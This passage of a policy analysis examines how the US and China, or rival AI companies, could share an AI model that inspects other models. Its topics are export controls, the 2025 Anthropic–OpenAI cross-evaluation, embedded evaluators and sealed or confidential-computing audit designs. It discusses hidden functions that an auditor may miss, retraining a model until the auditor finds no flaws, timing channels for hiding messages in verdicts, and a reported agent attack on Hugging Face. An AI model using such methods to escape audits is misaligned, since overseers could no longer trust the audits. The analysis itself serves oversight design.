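Some months of transfer also matter more than others. Capability that the lagging party would soon have reached on its own may matter little, unless it can use the head start to speed up its own research or carry out an attack. A month that takes it past a dangerous threshold may matter more than all the others combined. The value of the agreement also changes with politics. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible.

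The model assumes that both sides know L, but perhaps only the leader does. It could show the inspectors its second-best system and keep its best one secret. The lagging party would then set the floor too low, and might accept an inspector that could not audit the leader's best system even if someone later found it.

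## What the United States and China would accept

Neither government appears to have said publicly how capable an inspector it would accept, or whether it would accept one at all. The best evidence is how each treats the other's AI models today. That evidence probably makes both look stricter than they would be in a negotiation, because neither currently gets an agreement in return for allowing the other's models. The ceilings below are rough inferences from that conduct.

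### How the United States began to restrict AI models

Export controls let the US government stop companies from supplying certain technology to foreigners without its permission. In AI, the government had mostly used these controls on chips, but in 2026 it also applied them to models.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. It shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, a scheme to help organisations defend their systems, which grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

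On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users.

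MacCarthy calls this a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide whether to allow a model for public use, reserve it for approved users or ban it.

Under such a regime, China would probably need American permission even to use a strong inspector remotely. The foreign access that the order restricted was remote use, because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights. Controls on handing over weights would presumably be at least as strict, because nobody can take the weights back. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Officials may therefore decide about each model separately, as they did with Fable and Mythos.

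If the US government had agreed to share an inspector, it could grant the permission. The controls would matter more afterwards, because a later administration could use them to cut off access without formally leaving the agreement.

### The American ceiling

The decisions of 2026 suggest what the United States would allow for each way of sharing an inspector.

| What China would receive | Closest precedent | Likely American answer |
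|---|---|---|
| Weights of an American open-weight model | The government does not restrict these models and has encouraged them | Yes |
| Remote use of a strong model with safeguards | The government lifted its controls on Fable 5, though American companies officially do not serve users in China | Possibly |
| Remote use of a strong model without safeguards | Only approved US users may have Mythos 5 | No, without a major change of policy |
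| Weights of a leading closed model | None | Almost certainly no |

Safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal in these decisions, since Fable 5 is a version of Mythos. That counts against a shared inspector of dangerous capabilities, which would have to work without safeguards. Officials would probably treat it like Mythos.

The United States seems unwilling to let China have the weights of a model much more capable than those China can already run. American companies are allowed to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, but this gives China little that is new because the strongest recent open-weight models are mostly Chinese. If the United States would share nothing better than China's own best system, then under the bargaining model in the previous section, a shared inspector is possible only while the American lead is no longer than the workable gap. Every published estimate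 of the lead is longer than the illustrative gap of two months.

Chip sales suggest the ceiling could be somewhat higher if the United States got something in return. Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced AI chip that China could buy with a licence in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States might similarly offer an inspector one generation behind its best. But a rival with one copy of the weights can make as many more as it likes, so officials couldn't limit the quantity as they can with chips.

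American policy was also getting stricter. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A government worried about such rentals would probably also object to China renting its AI inspector.

Public statements also suggest that the United States wants to keep its lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent said "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*) and argued that leading American laboratories are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". If he believes this literally, he could value even one month of lead more than any agreement.

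Trump has also said that he and Xi Jinping both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Elsewhere he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. These remarks make a high ceiling unlikely, though they don't establish an exact one.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which is another reason for a low ceiling. If the United States has a six-month lead and leaks through the inspector shorten it by a month, the United States can slow down by only five months. This limit applies if the United States slows down alone. If China verifiably slowed down too, the United States could slow down by more than its lead, and losing a month of that lead to make this possible might be justified.

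### Whether to sign anything

Even American analysts who favour talks with China often want to stop well short of an agreement that would need an inspector.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talking with China but opposes signing any agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, but Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

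R Street expects AI to be harder still, because AI has no measurable quantity like tonnage and research that complies with a treaty looks the same as research that violates it. R Street also fears that rivals would use any limits on American companies to catch up.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so its failure supports using inspectors at least as much as it counts against agreements. But an inspector would not have stopped Japan from openly leaving the naval treaty, and a shared AI inspector that a party could copy might make leaving more tempting. R Street's claim that compliance is invisible seems too strong for simple checks, such as confirming a declared training run, though it is nearly true for hidden aims.

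MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want regular exchanges between technical experts but no negotiation. The two sides would compare how they test for and reduce a few dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Each side would then act for its own reasons, whatever the other did.

MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions might benefit from using the latest American models for cyber defence. But they would keep the subject off the agenda, and they quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive". If supporters of cooperation will not discuss access for defence, there is little American support for sharing an inspector that could also be used for attacks.

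Sheehan (2026) proposes a similar approach, "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, and addresses the transfer problem more directly. Working out how to test for a capability can be close to working out how to build it, so he would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

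A single test for a dangerous capability might meet that standard, but an inspector's weights probably would not, because they contain so much general ability. The standard is also hard to apply because nobody can measure safety and capability in comparable units, and a 2% gain could matter a great deal if it were in cyberattack.

Parallel safety work needs no shared inspector, because neither side's restraint depends on the other's. Sheehan expects the talks to show whether the other side understands a risk and has thought seriously about it. He accepts that understanding a risk and taking it seriously do not guarantee action, and that the approach may prove insufficient as the technology develops.

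MacCarthy has separately proposed a system closer to inspection, in which a neutral technical body would set safety standards and authorised auditors would test every model against them before release. Companies that host open models would have to make sure that any foreign ones had passed the tests.

This would work well for American auditors, who could download a Chinese open-weight model and test it with the best American inspector without giving China anything. Chinese auditors could not do the same with a closed American model. MacCarthy suggests that China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one, but China's recent conduct makes the second option hard to imagine.

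### Why China would distrust an American inspector

China has never approved any American AI models for domestic use, but Chinese researchers and companies have often used them through overseas proxies, which the authorities tolerated. MacCarthy reports that the authorities have now told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States monitor users. He does not quote the instructions, so their exact scope is unclear.

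An inspector would see much more than a chatbot does, including the weights, data and code of any Chinese model it examined. Even if it examined only American models, Chinese officials would have to tell it what to look for, which could reveal what they feared or already knew.

Some Americans openly hope to learn about China from safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the talks offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect may help persuade American sceptics, but it also gives China a reason to refuse inspectors, similar to the one Iraq had.

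The Fable order gives China another reason for distrust. Fable disappeared from public use days after its release, and MacCarthy argues that the discovery of this "kill switch" will make other countries reluctant to depend only on American models. If China could use an inspector only through American servers, the US government could stop the inspections with one order, perhaps when an American company had something to hide.

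If China used the inspector remotely, the United States could cut off its access. That makes the inspector safer for the United States to offer but less useful to China. China could avoid this danger by keeping a copy of the weights, but a copy is what the United States would be least willing to provide.

China may not want every American capability it can get. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200 chips because China is trying to build its own. He has an interest in playing down the effect of the sales, and the weak demand may have other causes, but a government trying to avoid dependence on American chips might not want to depend on an American inspector either. But the Chinese think tank's request for Mythos shows that at least one institution wanted a strong American model despite such concerns.

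### Why China would refuse to freeze the gap

China says it wants to cooperate on AI safety. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Chinese officials attach conditions about equality. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said China wants fair global rules with the United Nations at the centre, and a relationship with the United States based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on 13 November for more dialogue on AI but opposed treating too many subjects as security issues.

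These statements do not mention inspectors, but they make it unlikely that China would accept an agreement that kept it permanently behind. How the agreement limited AI development would therefore matter as much as the inspector. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and both countries agree to stop improving their models today. China's models would stay six months behind American ones for as long as the agreement lasted. If both countries instead agreed not to go beyond today's best American model, China could keep improving its models until they reached that level, and the American lead would disappear.

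China would have good reason to reject the first agreement, and many in Washington would reject the second for the reason R Street gives. A compromise could let China close part of the gap, but the two sides would have to agree on how much.

Some Americans would like the limits to fall more heavily on China. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes agreements would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as long as possible. Chinese officials who already suspect that safety talks are meant to hold China back could easily cite this combination as evidence.

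China's Commerce Ministry has made the same accusation about controls already in force. On 1 December it said that the American rules on overseas computing power were an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. It also said that Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets had no factual basis.

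China may be becoming more protective of its own models too. MacCarthy reports that it is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He and Schonander say in their Brookings article of the same day that almost all Chinese models are open source, so the change seems to be in its early stages.

If China did close its best models, the parties would have a harder time building a shared inspector from open weights. The best Chinese open-weight model would fall behind the best private one, and an inspector based on it might no longer be good enough to inspect even China's own models. American auditors would also lose the ability to download those models and test them in the United States. China would then have more to lose from an inspection, and the United States would have more reason to ask for one.

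China already requires developers to register and test many models, as Sheehan notes, so it might prefer that each government inspect its own companies. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They could agree on such duties without a shared inspector, but each would have to take the other's word that its developers had complied.

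### The November round

The two governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. As of 4 December, neither seems to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether the round took place or whether inspections or distillation were on the agenda. In remarks beforehand, Bessent mentioned testing methods and human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

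EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, ten days before the planned round, public statements did not explain who would staff the agreed channel for reporting AI incidents or what would happen after an alert. A shared inspector would raise the same questions about who staffs it and what happens after a verdict, and much more would be at stake.

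The talks' link to trade may also be a problem. The first round took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and UDN reports that preparations for the second used the same framework. Sheehan, like MacCarthy and Schonander, warns against letting China exchange safety promises for looser chip controls. He thinks a government that acts on safety only as a concession will carry out the measures badly.

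A shared inspector would require a bargain, because the leader would give up capability and want something in return. Trade negotiators are used to making bargains, but they are less suited to deciding whether an inspector works. R Street argues that the Treasury should not set technical standards for AI safety.

The United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The next chance to give the current talks a clearer purpose may be the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

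### What would move each ceiling

How capable an inspector the United States would accept depends mainly on what China could do with it. China's limit depends more on whether it can trust the inspector and whether the agreement leaves China room to catch up.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred ceiling | For weights, about the best system China can already run | An inspector that China built or can examine thoroughly |
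| What would raise it | A lower leak rate, a shorter lead, or an incident that made an agreement seem more valuable | Access to the weights and training records, better Chinese auditing, or limits that let China catch up |
| What would lower it | New evidence of distillation or theft, or a belief that a small lead could be decisive | Another sudden export order, or evidence that an American model had spied on its users |

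If the best American system is six months ahead of China's best, and an inspector can audit systems up to two months ahead of itself, then the inspector must be at least four months ahead of China's best system to audit the best American one. The United States seems willing to share an inspector's weights only if the inspector is no more capable than China's best system. If China can also check an inspector across a two-month gap, it would accept one up to two months ahead of its best system. The required inspector therefore exceeds the apparent American limit by four months and the Chinese limit by two. The two-month gap is an invented figure, but a larger gap would raise the Chinese limit and leave the American one unchanged.

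Some changes that would raise one ceiling would lower the other, such as giving China the weights and training records.

A serious incident could lead both countries to accept more by making an agreement more valuable, but the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the two governments agreed in September to warn each other of AI incidents, but the United States tightened its chip controls again in November.

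Better Chinese auditing may be a more promising way to raise China's ceiling, because Chinese experts who were better at finding hidden functions could trust a stronger inspector. Sheehan notes that research on the safety of the most advanced models is newer in China than in the United States, and he thinks shared approaches to testing could be among the most valuable results of the talks. The United States would lose something by teaching Chinese experts, but probably much less than by handing over the inspector's weights.

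## What competing AI companies accept from each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken some of the steps that the US and Chinese governments have only started to discuss. They tested each other's models in 2025, and in 2026 both let outside evaluators examine unreleased systems. Each company shows these evaluators far more than it showed its rival.

### The 2025 exchange

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its results the same day.

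Each company used the other's models through an API, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model. API access does not include weights, training data or training code. Both companies relaxed some filters outside the model that would have interfered with the tests.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
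| What the tests covered | Flattery, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, attempts to bypass safeguards, false answers, scheming |
| Some of the findings | o3 did as well as Claude or better on most tests; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with misuse | Claude handled conflicting instructions well, resisted some attempts to bypass its safeguards less well than o3, and declined up to 70% of factual questions |

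The two companies did not have quite equal access. OpenAI's report quotes passages of Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

Anthropic did much of its testing with an AI inspector. An agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played users and invented unusual situations for the OpenAI models. Claude then scored the conversations with the tested model's name hidden. The scores were most believable for serious misuse. In the more complicated tests of deception and self-preservation, the agent often failed to set up the situations properly and the scorer struggled to follow what the models had done, so Anthropic published no figures for them.

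Each company also designed its tests around its own models. Anthropic used a set-up built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had devised to trip up OpenAI's models, so it expected Claude to do well on them. An inspector built by one company could therefore misjudge the other's models even if its builder is honest.

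The exchange avoided the transfer problem because both companies already had models good enough to do the testing, so neither had to lend the other an inspector. The models they tested were also already on sale. Some know-how did pass between them. Bowman and colleagues say that testing OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its own tools, and Anthropic was preparing to release its auditing agent. But another company can run a published agent on its own model, so Anthropic could share the method without sharing Claude's weights.

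Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. The second exchange that the two companies nearly agreed on in 2026 would also have covered only public models.

### Where testing ends and competing begins

On 29 July 2025, after the tests but before the results were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

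The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic called OpenAI's use of its coding tools a direct violation of its terms, but said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI described its actions as "industry standard".

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have agreed that rivals may test each other's models, but not on what counts as a test. The same comparison can reveal a safety problem and show engineers what to improve before a launch. Anthropic could see the requests OpenAI sent, but it would have had to guess what OpenAI did with the answers. Rivals that limited a shared inspector to "audits" would have the same disagreement unless they listed the permitted tests in advance. Such a list would remove much of the advantage of an inspector that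 can invent new tests.

Anthropic could enforce its terms without a court because Claude ran on servers it controlled. OpenAI lost access to Claude within weeks of a successful joint project, so a lagging party has another reason to worry about an inspector that the leader can switch off.

### Outside evaluators who work inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to accepting embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company but for an outside organisation. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give evaluators the same "employee-like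 access".

In September, Anthropic said its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, but it was still working out what evaluators could see, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The two best-documented arrangements differ considerably.

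| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information whose release is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
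| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with anyone else |
| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |

The details of METR's access come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators start with less access. At the lowest of three levels, they carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

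*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and press reports describe Apollo's terms. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

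### What evaluators may take away

Both companies worry that embedded evaluators will remember what they see and may later work for a competitor, according to the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. The measures under discussion in October included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's published rules include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, presumably before an assessor takes certain other jobs.

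Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic is generally willing to share architectural details after an internal review if the assessment requires them. The embedded team is also cut off from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

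That separation matters because METR also assesses OpenAI and is studying the company's largest reinforcement learning run. An organisation with access to several rivals is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

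Published evaluations may also expose the companies' trade secrets, because a detail relevant to a model's risk may itself be a trade secret. The reasons an AI inspector gives for failing a model might include such details. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

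The evaluators are also not fully independent, because the companies choose them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, but that Anthropic and Accenture, Faculty's parent company, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together.

Even unpaid evaluators depend on developers to invite them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two nonprofits stood by their findings but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

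Human evaluators will probably need an AI inspector as well. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that researchers in the Hugging Face investigation had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than humans'. Even with embedded human evaluators, companies would therefore still have to decide whose model should read a rival's files.

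### How rivalry between companies differs

An American company can sue an American rival that misuses an inspector, and the prospect of damages may prevent some misuse. But a court can't make engineers forget what they learned, and the injured company would have to prove where the rival's improvement came from. Contracts also offer little protection when they can't be enforced against the other party. Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies distilled its models despite its contract terms.

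Staff already carry know-how between companies when they change jobs. Amodei, for example, worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. If a training method is likely to reach competitors within a year anyway, the leader loses less by revealing it in an inspection. Knowledge also leaks between states through spies and emigrants, but a state's best engineers rarely move straight to a rival's equivalent project.

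A weaker company would have a strong commercial reason to copy the leader's inspector. It could use the copy to improve its own products, or sell access to the copy for less than the leader charges because it had not paid for the training. The leader would lose customers, but its security would probably not be affected.

A leader could also charge for the inspector, and the fee would count towards its benefit from the agreement. In the bargaining model, if a quarter of the inspector's extra capability leaks, a fee worth one month of lead would raise the longest lead at which the leader would still accept the agreement from six months to ten. The fee would not help the weaker company trust the inspector.

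### One company's model as everyone's auditor

Researchers already use one developer's model to audit another's. In AuditBench, a Claude agent examined altered versions of Meta's Llama. Neither company had to trust the other, because Meta had published Llama's weights and the researchers could use Claude like any other customer.

An audit of an unreleased model would be harder to arrange. If Claude became the industry's standard auditor and ran on Anthropic's servers, every rival would have to send Anthropic its unreleased models' answers, and perhaps its training code. Anthropic would learn how each model worked and roughly when it would be ready. If Claude ran on the rivals' machines, they could copy its weights.

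The rivals would also learn from each detailed finding. They could retrain their models until Claude found no more flaws, which might remove them or only hide them from Claude. Flaws that Claude tends to miss could then spread through the industry.

Anthropic would also decide what the auditor could test. For its own audits, it could loosen safeguards like those that hampered Slater and colleagues, while leaving them on for everyone else's. It could also withdraw the service altogether.

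Using auditors from several companies would reduce these problems, since each would probably miss different things. But a company whose best model was well behind the leader's could not contribute a useful auditor, and every additional auditor would give another rival a view of the leader's model.

### What governments could copy

The 2025 exchange is the easiest part to copy. The United States and China could test each other's public models through APIs with some filters relaxed, and neither would have to hand over weights. Even this would require the United States to change its policy, because relaxed filters would give Chinese testers some of what the government withheld when it restricted Mythos. These tests would also leave out the unreleased models that matter most.

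A leader might protect more than that. Anthropic chose METR, supports its work and has binding agreements with it, but still withholds its model architecture from METR's embedded evaluators. The United States would presumably withhold at least as much from Chinese inspectors, who would have no obligations to it once they returned home.

Companies in the same country are also subject to the same government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants future AI legislation to include embedded evaluators, and such a law could specify who chooses them and what they may see. No authority could impose such terms on both the United States and China. The two countries would have to agree on an organisation they both trusted, and China would find it hard to accept METR, an American nonprofit whose donors include Britain's AI Security Institute.

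## Ways to use a strong inspector without handing it over

A leader can let its rival benefit from a strong inspector without giving the rival a copy. In the bargaining model, the aim is to lower the leak rate until the leader can accept an inspector strong enough to audit the leader's models. Some designs restrict access to a strong inspector, while others share only what the lagging party already has and so must use a weaker one.

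### A trusted cluster that releases only a verdict

Both sides help secure the trusted cluster in the imagined inspection. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side provides, guards and runs the computers, which gives it good reason to believe the results. The inspected side controls the room around them. Its staff block or monitor every cable, keep radio signals in with a metal enclosure, watch the operators' screens and check that nobody carries out a storage device. The inspected side doesn't have to trust the computers, because nothing on them can leave the room without getting past these controls.

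With a shared inspector, the leader might have to bring the inspector and its own new model into a sealed room, along with the data and code behind that model. The lagging party could add secret tests of its own. Only a pass or fail would come out. One bit per inspection is far too little to smuggle out the weights, and the lagging party gets no answers to train on and hardly any know-how. The design therefore narrows all three routes of transfer for as long as the room stays sealed.

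Afterwards the operators wipe the inspector's memory, but the leader has no reason to believe that its rival's computers have erased the weights. The leader could insist on destroying the chips. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 H100s, which would cost $390,000 at the $30,000 a chip that Baker and colleagues cite. Even 100 chips would cost $3 million, far less than training a frontier model. The rival would want to examine the chips first, in case the leader had tampered with them.

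Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose that the two sides build, maintain and secure a neutral data centre together. Their scheme also makes it harder for the leader to submit a harmless model while running a different one:

1. While the leader trains or runs a model in its own data centre, special hardware there produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix what a piece of data was without revealing it.
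2. The leader later loads the data into the neutral data centre, whose computers check it against the commitments.
3. The inspecting side loads its secret tests.
4. The computers run the tests, and only the results leave.

A neutral data centre that held the leader's best models would be an obvious target. Harack and colleagues cite earlier research finding that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks from the world's most capable institutions. The host country could also seize the building. To guard against seizure, the parties could install hardware that stops working when someone takes it by force, as some nuclear weapons have locks against unauthorised use.

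A leak from such a building would probably be all or nothing. If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival steals the whole inspector during the agreement, the expected leak rate is 0.1. With the illustrative values used earlier, the leader could then accept a lead of up to 12 months, or only six months if the chance of theft were 25%. A cautious leader would accept less, because it would care more about the worst case than the average.

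It is harder to show the lagging party that the inspector judged honestly, and a sealed room does not do this. The lagging party could submit models with planted flaws and learn only how many the inspector caught. This would measure the inspector's skill without releasing transcripts the lagging party could learn from. But it would not reveal a hidden function in the inspector, and the lagging party's own auditor might be too weak to find one even if it could examine the inspector's weights inside the room. A trusted cluster therefore raises the leader's ceiling much more than the lagging party's.

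### A capable model as the trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that a capable AI model could replace a person whom two sides trust with their secrets. In a classic puzzle, for example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes to each other. The two sides would agree on the model, the exact prompt, what each may put in and what may come out. For the millionaires, the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second".

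The model must keep nothing from one use to the next. The system around it must control where information can flow, and users must be able to check that control. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. Both approve a model and a prompt. The model reads the company's code and database and can output only "yes" or "no". An AI inspector could read a leader's training code under the same restrictions. The lagging party would get almost no answers to train on, and it would learn little about the leader's methods unless it could choose a long series of questions.

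Restricting the inspector's output does not show the lagging party that it can trust the model. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model for known backdoors, which a lagging party would struggle to do with the leader's inspector. They also point out that, with today's secure hardware, users can fully check what is running only if the model and its software are open. They suggest that a public model could examine software that has to stay private and report any problems, giving users a "soft guarantee". Rivals could use an open-weight model to examine a secret inspector in this way, but a weaker model would again be auditing a stronger one.

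The researchers also tested whether a model could do an exact task reliably. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, 1,000 random networks of five to 25 points, each with a proposed colouring in three colours. A colouring is valid if no two connected points have the same colour. The model judged only 35% of the colourings correctly. When it accepted a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it accepted only 14% of the valid ones.

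That model is now old, and current ones would probably do much better. The more lasting result is that the model wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself. A strong inspector could likewise write an ordinary program for a particular check, and both sides could read the program before running it. The lagging party would then not have to trust the inspector's judgement on that check. But a program that finds a subtle violation might also show how to commit one, or reveal something about the leader's code. Nobody can write such a program to detect a hidden aim that they cannot describe, either.

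### Confidential computing and a working prototype

Confidential computing uses security features in chips to hide data even from the computer's owner. Each party encrypts its data and allows only one agreed program, on specific hardware, to decrypt it. The chip isolates the program while it runs, then signs a certificate showing which program produced the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute used some existing versions in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. Researchers have breached current confidential computing hardware, so rivals could not safely rely on it alone.

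Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype of the kind of system that Shumailov and colleagues proposed. It runs a language model inside confidential-computing hardware. They trained the model to resist prompts designed to extract secrets, and a second model reads every answer and rewrites any that still reveal one. The chip's certificate records the model, the inputs and the output together. Each answer takes a fixed amount of computing, whatever its length, so an observer cannot learn anything from the timing. The same precaution would stop an inspector from hiding a message in how long it took to reach a verdict.

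In the test most like an inspection, one party supplied a private document and others asked questions about it. The researchers used three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters and attacked them with prompts written to extract protected details. The unprotected models used for comparison also ran inside secure hardware, so the comparison shows the effect of the added protections.

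| Measure | Without the added protections | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Attacks that revealed a secret, directly or in other words | 59% to 100% | 1% to 3% |
| Score on unrelated multiple-choice questions | 63% to 72% | 57% to 68% |
| Time for each answer | 2 to 3 seconds | 11 to 12 seconds, or about 40 if the answer needs rewriting |

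The certificates added about 0.1% to the running time. Purely cryptographic methods, which don't require trusting a chip, are far slower. Duddu and He cite one that takes about five minutes per token with a model of similar size. At that speed, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attempt at its simulated network attack would take about 950 years.

The prototype was less successful at finding what several private collections had in common, where the protections lowered one model's score from 0.78 to 0.64. Bulk reading would also be slow. In a test with a private database, the models took about two seconds or more per short passage, so 1,000 chips reading a billion passages one at a time would need at least 23 days.

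The leakage results look very good, but they apply to a much easier kind of secret than an inspector would see. The protected details were things like names, places and dates, which software had marked in advance. Duddu and He note that their figures don't count anything the software missed. A leader's know-how is often an idea that can be expressed in many ways, so a filter would have more trouble recognising it.

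The filter also protects the information the model reads but not the model's capabilities, so a lagging party that received full written answers could still train its own model on them. For a shared inspector, limiting the output to "yes" or "no" probably matters more than filtering it, although the filter could help if the parties had agreed to include a short explanation with a failed inspection.

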